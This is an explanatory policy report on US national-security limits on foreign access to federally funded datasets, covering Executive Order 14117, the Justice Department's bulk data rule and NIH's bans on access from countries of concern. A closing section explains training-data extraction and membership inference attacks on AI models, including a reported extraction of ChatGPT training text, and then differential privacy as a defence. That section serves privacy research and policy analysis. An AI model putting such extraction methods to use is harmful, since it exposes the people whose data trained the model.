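# National security limits on foreign access to federally funded datasets in the United States

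## Executive Order 14117 and the Justice Department's rule on bulk data

The United States government pays for many of the datasets that scientists rely on, and since 2024 it has limited foreign access to some of them. The limits apply to six countries, most importantly China, and cover personal data about Americans, including genomes that researchers collected with public money.

Federal policy had long favored releasing data. According to the Congressional Research Service's *OMB Releases OPEN Government Data Act Guidance* (2025), a law of January 2019 generally requires agencies to list their data and make them available for public use. Scientists want the data, as do artificial intelligence developers, who train models on them. Some officials fear that rival states will use the same data against the United States. Deciding which publicly funded datasets should stay open, and to whom,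 requires knowing exactly which data each restriction covers.

Agencies share research data in two main ways. Anyone may download open data, while applicants get controlled-access data only after reviewers approve their requests. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, keeps individual-level genetic data under controlled access in repositories such as dbGaP, its database of genotypes and phenotypes.

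### The threats behind the order

President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14117* on February 28, 2024 (Biden, 2024). The order expanded a national emergency dating from 2019 and invoked the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the statute behind most American sanctions. The first dangers it lists are espionage and blackmail. A foreign government could build profiles of federal employees and soldiers, or collect information on dissidents, journalists and activists to intimidate them.

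The order describes two ways a foreign intelligence service can use AI. It can analyze data it already holds, matching patterns across unrelated datasets to find people whose ties to the federal government no single dataset would show. It can also train AI on the data to get better at exploiting them. Biden added that removing names protects people less and less, because large datasets and better technology make it easier to identify the person behind each record.

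The evidence is very good for location data. The Department of Justice, in *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), cites journalists who bought phone data from an American broker and found 38,474 location signals inside a German air base where the United States reportedly stores nuclear weapons. *Closing the Front Door* (Licata, 2026) describes a Duke University team that posed as foreign buyers and paid between 12 and 32 cents a record for information on nearly 30,000 service members. Lee Licata helped run the Justice Department's program and wants Congress to fund it, but the Duke purchases happened regardless of the program's merits.

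The public case for restricting access to genomic data is weaker. Licata writes that such data can help people build biological weapons and can expose intelligence officers and their families, but describes no instance of either. The Justice Department also relied on classified material, though it says the rule would be the same without it.

The order maintained the government's general commitment to open science. It told the Attorney General to take account of the government's legal duties on public access to taxpayer-funded research, and it ruled out any general requirement to store data inside the United States. For research grants, it told the Secretaries of Defense, Health and Human Services, and Veterans Affairs and the director of the National Science Foundation to consider, but did not require, barring assistance that gives countries of concern access to Americans' bulk sensitive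 data or attaching security conditions to it. These officials also had to write guidance for research institutions and report on their progress within a year. A clause near the end of the order exempted work under federal grants and contracts from its prohibitions, and this exemption shaped the Justice Department's later work.

### Who and what the rule covers

The Justice Department published its rule on January 8, 2025, as Part 202 of Title 28 of the Code of Federal Regulations, and calls the regime the Data Security Program. The rule applies only when a US person knowingly enters a deal that gives a country of concern or a covered person access to data of a listed type. The deal must also involve an exchange of money or something else of value and, with one exception, the amount of data must reach a minimum.

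The countries of concern are China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. According to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Issues Final Rule to Address Urgent National Security Risks*, covered persons include foreign companies that have their principal place of business in a country of concern, are organized under its laws, or are at least half owned by its government. They also include foreign companies at least half owned by covered persons, and foreign individuals who live mainly in a country of concern or work for its government or for a covered company. The Attorney General can designate others by name, wherever they are.

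Nationality alone does not make someone a covered person. The order defines anyone inside the United States as a US person, so a Chinese postdoc in Boston is a US person unless the department designates them as a covered person. If the postdoc moves back to Shanghai permanently, they become a covered person.

Each type of data has its own bulk threshold, the number of US persons or devices above which the rule applies:

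| Type of data | Examples | Bulk threshold: more than |
|---|---|---|
| Human genomic data | DNA sequences | 100 US persons |
| Other 'omic data | Large-scale measurements of DNA's modifications, proteins or RNA | 1,000 US persons |
| Biometric identifiers | Facial images, voice prints, retina scans | 1,000 US persons |
| Precise geolocation data | GPS coordinates | 1,000 US devices |
| Personal health data | Diagnoses, test results, vital signs | 10,000 US persons |
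| Personal financial data | Bank accounts, payment history | 10,000 US persons |
| Covered personal identifiers | Social Security numbers, names linked to device identifiers | 100,000 US persons |

When a dataset combines several types of data, the lowest threshold among them applies. A hospital file that holds both genomes and medical records therefore becomes bulk data above 100 patients, whereas medical records alone would have to exceed 10,000. A seller cannot stay under the limit by splitting a dataset into small lots, because the count covers the preceding 12 months and, as *Act before the notice arrives* (Anderson, Lim and Haylamaz, 2026) explains, adds together all deals with the same counterparty. Anonymizing or encrypting the data does not change the count, which is a sharp break with most American privacy law.

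The rule protects government-related data in any quantity, even below the thresholds that apply to other data. One kind is precise location data from areas on a list that the department publishes. The other is sensitive personal data that a seller markets as linked to current or recent federal employees or contractors, including the military. Data falls into this second group because of how it is marketed, and the Code of Federal Regulations (2025) includes the example of a dataset sold as "military personnel who like to read".

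The rule covers only data that relate to individuals. It therefore does not restrict access to crop genomes or telescope images, however useful they may be for training a model. This limit matters in the dispute over open science data.

### Prohibited and restricted deals

The rule prohibits two kinds of deals unless an exemption or a license applies. The first is data brokerage, which means selling data, licensing access to them, or making a similar commercial transfer to someone who did not collect them from the people concerned. The second is any listed type of deal that gives a country of concern or covered person access to bulk 'omic data, or to human biospecimens, such as blood or tissue, from which a laboratory could derive such data.

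Vendor, employment and investment agreements are usually restricted rather than prohibited, and purely passive investments are exempt. An American insurer may hire a software contractor in Beijing if it meets security requirements from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the federal civilian cybersecurity office. These include access controls, encryption and masking, which are meant to let the contractor do the job without seeing usable records. The insurer must also run a written compliance program, commission an independent audit every year and keep records for ten years. Meeting these requirements is not enough for bulk 'omic data. An employment or vendor contract that hands over more than 100 genomes is prohibited even if the data are well encrypted.

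A US company may still sell bulk data to a firm in another country, such as Germany, but the contract must prohibit the buyer from passing the data on, through brokerage, to a country of concern or a covered person.

The condition that something of value must change hands greatly narrows the rule's reach in universities. Officials told the universities' association COGR that the parties need not be commercial; any payment or other consideration in return for the data would make a transfer commercial. However, COGR (2025) reported to its members that the department accepted in the final rule that a shared interest in research, or the prospect of writing a paper together, is not enough without something more. On that reading, an American scientist who sends 500 genomes to a colleague in Shanghai for free, hoping for a joint paper, appears to stay within the law, but would break it by paying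 the colleague's laboratory to analyze them. This distinction is odd if the worry is that China will hold the genomes, but it follows from the department's aim of regulating commerce.

The prohibitions and restrictions took effect on April 8, 2025. Requirements for due diligence and audits, along with some reporting requirements, followed on October 5. The maximum civil penalty was initially $368,136 or twice the value of the deal, whichever is greater. Anderson and colleagues report that inflation had raised the fixed sum to $377,700 by August 2026. For willful violations, a court can impose a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison.

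### Federal grants and open data

Two limits on the rule matter more than any others for publicly funded datasets.

Section 202.504 exempts the official business of the federal government and transactions "pursuant to a grant, contract, or other agreement" with it. In one example in the Code of Federal Regulations, a hospital with a federal grant for genomic research contracts with a covered laboratory and a covered researcher, giving both access to bulk genomic data. The contracts are exempt but would be illegal without the grant. In another example, a grant directs an institute to publish its genomic data in a database for researchers who pay a small annual fee, including researchers in countries of concern. This is also exempt, even though private donors cover part of the cost.

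But the exemption depends on the terms of the grant, so unrelated federal funding at a university is not enough. If the government pays only for the institute's equipment, and the grant neither funds nor authorizes the research and the sharing, a contract that gives a covered laboratory the genomes is not exempt.

The Justice Department exempted federally funded research from the rule because funding agencies can write their own conditions into grants, and it did not want grantees to answer to two regulators for the same data. The exemption leaves it to those agencies to protect Americans' data and does not imply that sharing the data is safe. It also covers the government's own databases, so the rule would not have stopped NIH from approving an applicant in Beijing for access to dbGaP. NIH later imposed its own restrictions, which cover funded research that the rule exempts.

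The other limit is the definition of sensitive personal data. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Sensitive personal data* (2025) excludes anything "at the time of the transaction, lawfully available to the public" in government records or widely distributed media, and gives unrestricted, open-access repositories as an example. The rule therefore does not apply to open data, even thousands of genomes. The exclusion does not cover controlled-access data, because a repository that vets its users is not unrestricted. The word "lawfully" should keep stolen files under the rule even after someone posts them online.

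Exempting open data makes practical sense, because a ban on selling what anyone can download would achieve nothing. But it also means that whoever chooses open over controlled access for a new dataset permanently exempts it from the bulk data rule.

### The universities' request

COGR, which represents more than 220 research universities and their affiliated medical centers and institutes, objected mainly that research without federal money had no exemption of its own (*Comments Submitted in Response to Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*, 2024). This research includes epidemiology and basic public health studies funded by foundations, companies or the universities themselves, and COGR argued that new diseases cross borders regardless of who funds the study. It wanted the hospital in the department's example to have the same freedom with private money as with a federal grant. Failing that, it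 asked for a general license, a standing permission for a whole class of transactions, because it thought applying separately for each project would be too slow. The department aims to answer applications within 45 days.

The Department of Justice refused, replying largely that the rule affected universities less than they feared. The rule does not cover unpaid collaboration, open repositories, or any flow of data to Americans. The department had also exempted certain clinical trials under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), regardless of who funds them. It held that other privately funded research lacks the protections and reporting duties that come with a federal grant or FDA oversight. Researchers could apply for a license.

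This reply does not answer COGR's stronger point. A genome is as revealing when a foundation pays to sequence it as when NIH does. In January 2025, the protections that justified treating the two differently were only conditions that agencies could impose, and the department's position depends on agencies having imposed them. The department did make a smaller concession to COGR by adding examples that confirm a federally funded project keeps its exemption when it also receives private money.

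### One hospital, one Shanghai laboratory

Suppose a hospital in Ohio pays a laboratory in Shanghai to sequence the DNA of 150 American patients for a research study.

If the deal is privately funded, it is illegal. The laboratory is a covered person because its principal place of business is in China. The payment makes the contract a vendor agreement, which would ordinarily be only restricted, but the data are genomic and cover more than 100 patients, so the outright ban on 'omic deals applies to all 150. The ban applies even if codes replace the patients' names. A deal covering 90 patients would fall under the threshold, but a second batch of 20 within the year would bring the total to 110 and put the hospital over it. The hospital could apply for a license. The deal might also be allowed if the study were an FDA-regulated trial with suitably coded data, or if the laboratory intended to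 use the samples solely to diagnose or treat the patients, since the rule's definition of biospecimens excludes such samples.

If a federal grant paid for the same study, including the sequencing, the contract would be exempt, as in a nearly identical example in the regulation. The hospital would still have to follow the terms of its grant, which may be stricter. Epstein Becker Green's *DOJ's Final Rule on Bulk Data Transfers* describes a September 2025 NIH policy that forbids awardees from sending human biospecimens to institutions in countries of concern. If the grant came from NIH, the shipment to Shanghai would therefore breach its terms even though the Justice Department's rule allows it.

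If the 150 genomes are instead already lawfully available in an open repository, and the hospital pays the laboratory only to analyze them, the rule does not apply, regardless of who funds the work. The laboratory could have downloaded the files itself. The genomes must already be public when the hospital sends them. If it sends them in March and publishes them in June, the March transfer is still a violation. Publishing the sequences also may not make it lawful to ship the blood samples they came from, because the exclusion is for public data and the ban on 'omic deals names biospecimens separately.

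### Enforcement up to December 2026

No government case under the rule appears to have become public by early December 2026. The department initially said it would "not prioritize civil enforcement actions" before July 8, 2025, TechTarget reported at the time. Licata, who helped build the program and is defending it, wrote in August 2026 that it had "largely remained inert" since the department issued guidance in April 2025. He urged the department to bring its first civil enforcement actions, among other steps. Anderson and colleagues, lawyers who advise companies on compliance, called enforcement "active" that same month, but they named no case that the department had brought, so their account does not contradict Licata's on that point.

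A staff shortage is probably part of the explanation. The Data Security Unit, one of seven units in the Foreign Investment Review Section of the department's National Security Division, is responsible for the rule. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Admits 'Unprecedented' National Security Staffing Challenges* describes a division short of staff while its work on foreign investment grows. The department as a whole lost 21 percent of its lawyers, or almost 2,700, between the end of 2024 and March 2026, according to Steptoe's *Antitrust Lawyer Migrations*. Neither source gives a figure for the Data Security Unit, so it is unclear how many people are left to enforce the rule. Money is also short. According to Licata, the department put the program's cost at roughly $15 million a year, and the administration's budget request for fiscal 2027 contains nothing for it.

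Private plaintiffs have moved faster than the government. The rule gives them no right to sue, so they rely on the Electronic Communications Privacy Act. Under that act, intercepting a message is normally lawful if one party consents, but not if the purpose is to commit a crime or a civil wrong. The plaintiffs argue that violating the bulk data rule counts as such a crime or wrong. On June 16, 2026, a federal court in Illinois refused to dismiss one such suit, against the advertising company Index Exchange. Law360's *Google Data Sharing With Temu Violates DOJ Rule, Suit Says* reports that a proposed class action in California accuses Google of sharing users' data with the Chinese retailer Temu. These suits concern data about internet users, and none of the suits that Anderson and colleagues list involves a research dataset.

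Congress has also passed a narrower law, the Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act (PADFAA) of April 2024. It forbids data brokers from transferring Americans' identifiable sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to entities those countries control. The Federal Trade Commission enforces it. Licata points out that it binds only third-party brokers, which deal in data they did not collect themselves. The law does not list Cuba or Venezuela, and it would not normally cover a hospital that shares its own patients' genomes.

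## NIH's ban on access from countries of concern

The Justice Department exempted federally funded research from the bulk data rule, leaving NIH to decide who could use the data in NIH repositories. On April 2, 2025, NIH announced that institutions in the six countries of concern would lose access on April 4.

### How researchers obtain the data

NIH's *Controlled-Access Data Repository Guidebook* (2025) describes the current procedure for requesting access. The applicant must be a permanent employee at the level of a professor or senior researcher, so a postdoc or graduate student can only work under someone else's application. The applicant states the research aims, study design and analysis plan, and explains how the work complies with any limits on the data's use. An official who can legally bind the institution must certify the request. NIH rejects requests sent from Gmail or any other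 address unconnected to the institution.

A Data Access Committee of federal employees then reviews the request. It mainly checks whether the proposed use fits what participants consented to, since some agreed only to research on one disease and others ruled out use by companies. Approval lasts at most 12 months, after which the researcher must apply for renewal.

The researcher and the institution both sign the terms of access, promising not to identify participants, sell the data or pass them to anyone not named in the request. They must report a breach within 24 hours and destroy their copies when the project ends. A collaborator at another institution must get approval through their own institution. NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data When Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) also bars users from sharing generative AI models trained on the genomes.

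According to USC's *NIH Controlled Access Data Repositories* (2026), users must also have the required security in place on their computers before they download any data. The baseline is NIST SP 800-171, a federal standard for sensitive government information held outside government. WashU describes it as a set of 110 security controls. NIH (2026) estimates that the forms alone take the investigator 45 minutes and the signing official 30 minutes per initial request.

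### The notice of April 2, 2025

Starting April 4, NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) barred "institutions located in countries of concern" from its controlled-access repositories and "associated data." Fierce Biotech's *NIH blocks researchers in China, Russia and other countries from multiple databases* quotes an NIH spokesperson as saying that the agency was also "ending any remaining ongoing projects" by researchers and institutions in those countries. Scientists whom NIH had already approved therefore lost access to the data partway through their work.

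The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that in April 2024, a year before the ban, NIH had told its committees to reject every new request from the six countries. NIH did this partly because it expected the executive order to lead to further limits and did not want to approve projects only to cut them off (*Human Genomic Data*, 2025). It kept renewing older approvals as a temporary policy until the April 2025 notice ended those renewals.

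NIH does not appear to have published a count of the users or projects it cut off. The closest figures are GAO's for fiscal year 2023, when NIH's restricted genomic repositories received about 47,200 requests. About 7 percent, or roughly 3,300, came from countries of concern, almost all of them from China. NIH approved around 78 percent of these, about the same rate as for other requests. The requests came from a smaller number of scientists, because one investigator often files several a year.

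The ban extends beyond repositories that hold genomes. GAO counted 21 restricted repositories with individual-level genomic data, while USC puts the number of NIH repositories under the access rules at 43. They include dbGaP and collections on Alzheimer's disease, mental illness, substance abuse and the adolescent brain. They also include the National Cancer Institute's SEER program, which collects statistics on cancer cases across the United States. Researchers in mainland China published 1,566 papers using SEER between 1999 and August 2020, including 459 in 2019. Fierce Biotech, citing Chinese press coverage, reported that researchers there could no longer log in from April 4.

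The notice applies only to controlled-access repositories, so anyone in China can still download data from GenBank, NIH's public archive of DNA sequences.

### An address instead of an owner

NIH restricts access based on where an institution is located, while the Justice Department's bulk data rule also considers who owns or employs the recipient. A Munich laboratory owned by a Shanghai company is a covered person under the Justice Department's rule, but the NIH notice does not bar it because it is in Germany. The Justice Department treats the Shanghai branch of an American company as a US person, but under the wording of NIH's notice, the branch loses access. Neither policy restricts access for a Chinese citizen employed by a university in Boston.

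NIH's ban applies regardless of how much data is shared or whether anyone pays for it. A hospital in Shanghai cannot obtain even a free copy of one patient's record, although the bulk data rule would exempt the release as official government business.

An applicant's location is easy to check, which matters because NIH handles tens of thousands of requests a year, but a rule based on location is also easy to evade. Two experts told GAO that Chinese businesses hide their origins by using front companies or changing names frequently, and a front company can rent an office in a country the ban does not cover, such as Singapore. A committee may still refuse an applicant it suspects, but the notice does not require it to ask who owns the applicant.

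Fierce Biotech asked NIH whether American scientists may forward repository data to colleagues who have lost access, but NIH did not answer. The standard terms that NIH issued five months later appear to forbid this. A user may share data only with collaborators who have approval through their own institutions, and an institution in Shanghai can no longer get approval.

Those terms apply to data obtained from a repository. A U.S. laboratory that sequences its own patients on an NIH grant also has its original files. In *NIH Controlled-Access Data Repository Security and Operational Standards*, Jacobs (2026) told investigators that NIH's repository standards do not necessarily govern how they share such files. This leaves a gap in the protection of NIH-funded data, because the Justice Department exempts sharing that a federal grant authorizes and does not regulate unpaid collaboration.

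### Extensions in 2025

On September 24, 2025, NIH (2025) issued security and operating standards for its controlled-access repositories. They apply to NIH-supported repositories that store research data long term or provide access to them, if those repositories rely on federal employees to review access requests in advance. Removing the federal employees from the review does not exempt a repository.

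Repositories had to block users in countries of concern immediately. NIH first set deadlines of November 1, 2025, for legal documentation and standard access procedures, and February 25, 2026, for everything else, but these were later pushed back. In April 2026, Jacobs, an official in NIH's Office of Science Policy, listed the deadlines as January 27, 2026, for legal documentation and standard access procedures, April 1 for data submission and security, and fall 2026 for the transparency requirements. Repositories must now be able to log each download with the user's name, institution and country, and must publish the names of approved users with a summary of each project.

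A repository that misses a deadline must shut off access for everyone, including Americans, unless it moves the data to a compliant repository or persuades NIH that the data no longer need controls. NIH will not consider the second option for human 'omic data.

The second notice of September 24 concerned blood, tissue and other human samples, including urine, hair and nail clippings. From October 24, 2025, NIH (2025) forbade anyone holding samples from US persons that were collected, stored, used or distributed with current NIH funding to send them, directly or indirectly, to institutions or parties in a country of concern. Unlike the bulk data rule, the ban has no minimum number, and the law firm Morrison Foerster points out that even one sample seems to count. The ban applies whether or not anyone could identify the donor.

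NIH allows three exceptions:

- Federal law or an international agreement requires or authorizes the transfer.
- In rare and compelling cases, only a facility in the country of concern has the necessary skill or equipment, the work cannot wait, and the donor consents.
- The donor asks for the transfer for their own diagnosis, prevention or treatment.

Anyone who uses an exception must record what they sent. The policy does not cover cell lines that were publicly or commercially available before October 24.

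The third extension would reach furthest, but it is still a proposal. In December 2025, NIH (2025) published a draft Controlled-Access Data Policy for all NIH-supported research that generates human data. Institutions would have to protect eleven types of data: covered personal identifiers, precise geolocation, biometric identifiers, genomic, epigenomic, proteomic and transcriptomic data, personal health data, personal financial data, individual-level clinical trial data, and images of the face or head. The first nine come from the Justice Department's rule, without its bulk thresholds, and NIH added the last two.

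Researchers could still release these data openly if participants had explicitly agreed and the institution judged the risk very low, or if federal law or an international agreement required or authorized it. Data shared before the policy took effect could stay as they were. A repository outside NIH could hold the protected data only if it reviewed requests in advance, verified users' identities, met the security standard and restricted sharing with countries of concern.

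The draft would close much of the Boston gap, because institutions would have to protect these data even if the data were not in a repository. It would also limit researchers' ability to take a dataset outside the bulk data rule by lawfully publishing it. Comments closed on March 18, 2026, and NIH does not appear to have issued a final version by early December.

| Measure | What it covers | Who cannot receive it | Minimum amount |
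|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk data rule | Listed types of personal data and related biospecimens, in commercial deals | Countries of concern and covered persons, with exceptions | Bulk thresholds, except for government-related data |
| NIH repository ban | Data in NIH's controlled-access repositories | Institutions located in a country of concern | None |
| NIH biospecimen ban | Samples from US persons handled with current NIH funding | Institutions or parties located in a country of concern | None |
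| NIH draft policy | Eleven types of human data from NIH-supported research | Anyone without approval, with added restrictions for countries of concern | None |

### NIH's reasons and the evidence for them

NIH cites the executive order and the Justice Department's rule for all of these measures, although neither required it to close its repositories. For the draft policy, it also cites GAO's criticism of how NIH monitors researchers and Congress's instruction to update its genomic data sharing policies to account for national security risks. Congress gave that instruction in the Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2023, which it passed in December 2022.

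NIH gave GAO more practical reasons for refusing new requests in 2024. A few requests from countries of concern had raised doubts about who was really applying. Reviewing the requests, which averaged more than 2,500 a year, took a great deal of work. NIH expected to reject many of them anyway because it doubted the applicants could meet its terms.

GAO reported little evidence that anyone in these countries misused repository data. NIH confirmed 40 violations of its genomic data policy between July 2018 and May 2024, and its officials said none involved a country of concern. Ten were failures to cite an NIH database in a publication. Seven were security breaches, such as compromised servers, and in three cases unapproved people gained access to data.

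NIH was poorly placed to detect misuse of its data. It learned of violations from researchers' own reports, whistleblowers and its review of renewal and closing paperwork, and it did not proactively check whether users encrypted the data or locked their server rooms. A user in Shanghai who secretly gave a dataset to a government laboratory would have had little reason to report it. The absence of known cases is therefore only weak evidence that the old system was safe, though it does not suggest that data leaked.

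GAO has since closed its recommendation on monitoring as implemented, citing the September 2025 standards. The web page for GAO's *Human Genomic Data* (2025) lists February 25, 2026, as the date from which repositories would fully meet those standards, but NIH later moved that date. GAO also recommended that NIH track how often its researchers use genetic services from companies tied to countries of concern. That recommendation remained open as of March 2026. In August 2024, NIH had 239 active awards with recipients or work sites in those countries. GAO identified 45 of them that might involve genetic services, but NIH could not tell GAO whether they did.

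A second GAO audit, *Research Security*, published in October 2026, covers grants, not access to repositories. NIH received 697 allegations of foreign interference between 2017 and 2025 and found that researchers had broken disclosure rules in 264 cases. The agency relies heavily on what researchers and institutions report about themselves, and generally checks it against other sources only when someone makes an allegation. A ban based on location does not address this problem, since a scientist with an undisclosed post in China may well apply from an American university.

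NIH's own security practices also needed improvement. HHS OIG's *The National Institutes of Health Needs to Improve the Cybersecurity* examined All of Us, a program that aims to enroll at least a million Americans. The inspector general found that NIH had not told the organization running the program's data center about national security concerns about genomic data, which made it harder for that organization to choose suitable safeguards.

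### Objections from scientists and universities

NIH officials gave GAO one of the better arguments against limiting access. They said that sharing genomic data with foreign scientists strengthens the American economy by speeding up discoveries. They also said that restrictions on foreigners burden researchers at home, which can slow research and give other countries a chance to lead. GAO published these remarks four weeks after NIH imposed the ban.

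Nobody seems to have measured the loss from the ban. Bhaven Sampat, an economist at Arizona State University, told reporters that science depends on "relatively free data flows", but said he was not familiar with the ban. The SEER papers show that Chinese scientists used the data heavily, but not how much American patients gained from the results.

The draft policy drew 142 comments, which NIH published in *Compiled Public Comments on the Request for Information*. Lucina Uddin of UCLA wrote that scientists in poorer settings cannot readily meet the security standard, so requiring it for de-identified data "effectively prevents data sharing". Susan Tapert of UC San Diego, who helps lead brain studies that supply data to thousands of investigators each year, supported protecting participants but called the standard excessive for data without names. Tapert argued that the standard was meant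 for government information whose loss could affect national security.

Randolph (2026), in *FASEB Responds to Proposed NIH Controlled-Access Data Policy*, reports that the Federation of American Societies for Experimental Biology doubted whether institutions could carry out the policy. The federation wanted clearer definitions of the protected data and more money for repositories, which would have to take in more of that data.

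The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that wants tougher controls on China, also asked NIH to reduce compliance costs while enforcing strict cybersecurity and uniform access rules (FDD, 2026).

Tapert's objection is strongest if the only danger is that someone will recognize a participant. It is weaker against the economic concern American intelligence officials described to GAO, that China could use large collections of American genomes to develop drugs and overtake American companies. Developing drugs doesn't require names, and a thief can copy the data from a badly protected university server as easily as from NIH. Keeping the data in one place is a cheaper way to reduce the risk of theft. All of Us already requires researchers to analyze its data on a cloud platform that alerts staff when someone moves a large amount.

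NIH does not appear to have replied to the comments, but it had anticipated some of them in its draft. It promised to remove duplicate requirements, asked what extra repository capacity researchers would need, and said it might publish guidance on data that usually need no controls, such as summary results. Its only concession on the burden of the security standard was the phrase "or equivalent," which lets repositories outside NIH meet a comparable standard instead.

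### What compliance involves at UCLA

UCLA announced a review process on October 23, 2026, a year after the biospecimen ban took effect. Daily Bruin's *UCLA to limit data sharing with 'countries of concern'* (2026) reports that two vice chancellors cited that ban and the bulk data rule in a campuswide email. They encouraged staff to set up contracts before transferring research materials and to consult the university's export control office before dealing with sanctioned countries. More than a dozen other universities have taken steps to comply with the federal restrictions.

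The student newspaper describes the requirements as a ban on sharing sensitive data and samples with anyone "associated with" the six countries. That is broader than either federal measure, but the exact federal rules are hard to apply, which makes a simpler rule tempting for a university.

Suppose a UCLA cancer researcher wants to send blood from 20 patients to Fudan University in Shanghai, which will pay for it. The reviewer must first find out who funded the samples. If current NIH money paid to collect or store them, the terms of that funding prohibit the shipment unless one of the three exceptions applies. If a foundation paid for everything, NIH's ban does not apply. The bulk data rule then applies only if other UCLA laboratories' deals with Fudan in the past 12 months bring the total above 100 people, so the reviewer needs records from the whole university.

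Whether the researcher can send DNA sequences instead depends on their source. NIH's terms forbid passing on files from dbGaP, even for free. Sequences the laboratory produced itself on an NIH grant may be lawful to share, depending on the grant, at least until NIH finalizes its draft.

Even a lawful transfer can be risky for the university. In August 2026 the Pentagon ordered UCLA and 29 other institutions to review their foreign partnerships and end those it considers problematic, or risk losing eligibility for federal research funding. Fudan is on the Pentagon's list.

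## AI models trained on NIH's restricted genomic data

A scientist in Boston whom NIH has approved to use dbGaP files is not allowed to send them to Shanghai, but may be able to train an AI model on them. A generative model of DNA learns from many genomes by adjusting its parameters, a large set of numbers, until it can predict likely sequences well. It can then write new sequences or help judge whether a mutation is harmful. The parameters are stored in an ordinary computer file, which anyone can copy, post online and run abroad without applying to NIH.

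Anyone who obtains a trained model can use its capabilities and may also be able to infer information about the people whose genomes it was trained on. NIH cited the second risk as its reason for restricting models.

### The notice of March 28, 2025

Five days before announcing its ban on access by countries of concern, NIH classified generative AI models, including their parameters, as data derivatives when approved users develop them from controlled-access data. Data derivatives stay under the same restrictions as the data they came from.

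Approved users may continue to train generative models on the data if NIH has approved that use. They may share a model only with collaborators who are also approved users, and they may not keep it after the project closes. The National Cancer Institute's *Important Reminders About the Use of AI and Protecting Human Genomic Data* says cancer researchers "must delete" their models at that point. A group that wants to keep its model can ask to renew the project. NIH also prohibits researchers from pasting controlled-access data into public AI tools.

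An early sentence in the notice is poorly drafted. It lists training, along with sharing and retaining, among the activities that may disclose data and therefore violate the terms. Read alone, it would ban the models altogether. However, the notice later specifically permits training, and NIH has since described its restrictions as covering only sharing and retention.

The notice does not cover models trained only on open data. It also does not seem to cover a model that a laboratory trains on genomes it sequenced itself and did not obtain from an NIH repository. NIH named only generative models, so it is less clear how the notice applies to models that only predict a patient's risk of disease, although these can also reveal information about their training data.

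In the notice, NIH discusses only accidental disclosure and does not mention China or the executive order. The notice still limits foreign access, because only approved users may receive a model and NIH no longer approves institutions in countries of concern.

If someone proved that a model disclosed nothing about any participant, NIH's stated reason for restricting it would no longer apply, but the model would be just as useful to a Chinese drug company. American intelligence officials had told government auditors that they feared this kind of commercial gain. For now, NIH restricts a model whether or not it discloses participants' information, because the agency counts every model trained on the restricted data as a derivative.

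The Justice Department's bulk data rule depends more on whether a model can reveal its training data. In one of the regulation's examples, a company trains a chatbot on Americans' bulk sensitive data and licenses it to covered persons, knowing that it can reproduce those data. The department treats that license as data brokerage, but acknowledges that licensing a chatbot may not in itself involve access to the data. The rule would probably not apply to a model that revealed none of its training data.

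### What a model can reveal

Memorization means that a model has stored pieces of its training data and can reproduce them. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), whose paper NIH lists as background, recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages of ChatGPT's training text, word for word, by spending about $200 on queries.

Membership inference tests whether a particular person's record was in the training data. A model often fits its training records slightly better than similar records it was not trained on, and an attacker looks for that difference. The attacker normally needs to have the person's genome already. The attack can show that the person took part in the study, which can reveal a diagnosis if, for example, everyone in the study had schizophrenia.

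Geneticists faced this problem long before generative AI. In 2008, Homer and colleagues showed that they could detect one person's DNA in a mixture even when it made up less than 0.1 percent of the total. They warned that summary statistics from genetic studies did not hide participants' identities either. NIH removed such statistics from open access that year and restored most of them a decade later.

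The best direct evidence on genomic models comes from *On Utility and Privacy in Synthetic Genomic Data* (2022), in which Oprisanu, Ganev and De Cristofaro compared six methods of generating artificial genomes. They tested how well the output reproduced real genetic statistics and how well it withstood membership inference attacks. No method combined high usefulness with strong privacy in every case. When the artificial data closely resembled the real data, some individuals often remained vulnerable to these attacks.

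That is good evidence that genomic models can expose participants, but it falls well short of showing that a foreign government could recover a useful collection of genomes from one. The attacks identify people whose genomes were in the training data, but the attacker must already have a person's genome to run the test and so gains no new ones. Memorized passages would be more useful to a government, but the ChatGPT result came from a text model. None of the five papers on NIH's list tests a model trained on genomes from NIH's repositories.

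There is also little evidence about the next step, matching a record to a named person. After a breach in 2026, the oversight committee of UK Biobank (2026), a British research database, found that work on re-identification suffers from "a lack of hard evidence and probabilistic rigour". It proposed commissioning outside research that would account for future AI models.

### NIH's request for advice and the 2026 terms

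NIH's *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools*, published on May 30, 2025, described the limits on models as a temporary pause and promised guidance on how researchers could keep and share models. NIH asked how serious the risk of leakage was, which privacy techniques might reduce it and what else might help. It did not ask what a model might be worth to a rival state. Comments closed on July 16, 2025.

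NIH does not appear to have issued the promised guidance by early December 2026, more than 20 months after the March 2025 notice. The delay matters most to groups whose projects are ending, since they must either renew the projects or destroy work that may have taken a lot of computing time.

NIH's *Update to Standard Language for Developer Terms of Access* (2026), dated April 24, does not mention AI. COGR's *Summary of Recent Updates to the NIH Genomic Data Sharing Policy* (2025) records NIH's clarification that the developer terms apply to federally funded work on building or maintaining its controlled-access repositories. A company that builds AI models is not a developer in this sense, and a repository developer who wants to do research on new methods must file an ordinary research request.

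The April update extended the terms for developers of repository software to NIH repositories outside the agency's genomic data policy. Access lasts two years at a time. Developers accept much the same limits as other users on selling, sharing and keeping the data and data derivatives. They must also declare that they know of no significant potential for their work to harm participants or US national security, and tell NIH within 24 hours if they learn of any. NIH's notice on generative models, by contrast, did not mention national security.

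### Differential privacy and synthetic data

One way to release a model more safely is to limit what it can learn about any one person. Under differential privacy, the researchers cap how far a single record can move the parameters during training, and add random noise. In its basic form, the guarantee compares two datasets, D and D′, that differ by one person's record. A training procedure M satisfies it if, for every set S of possible results,

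Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger protection. If an attacker initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that someone took part, studying the model can raise that probability to at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε). This limit is 73 percent when ε is 1 but over 99.9 percent when ε is 8, so describing a model as "differentially private" means little without giving ε.

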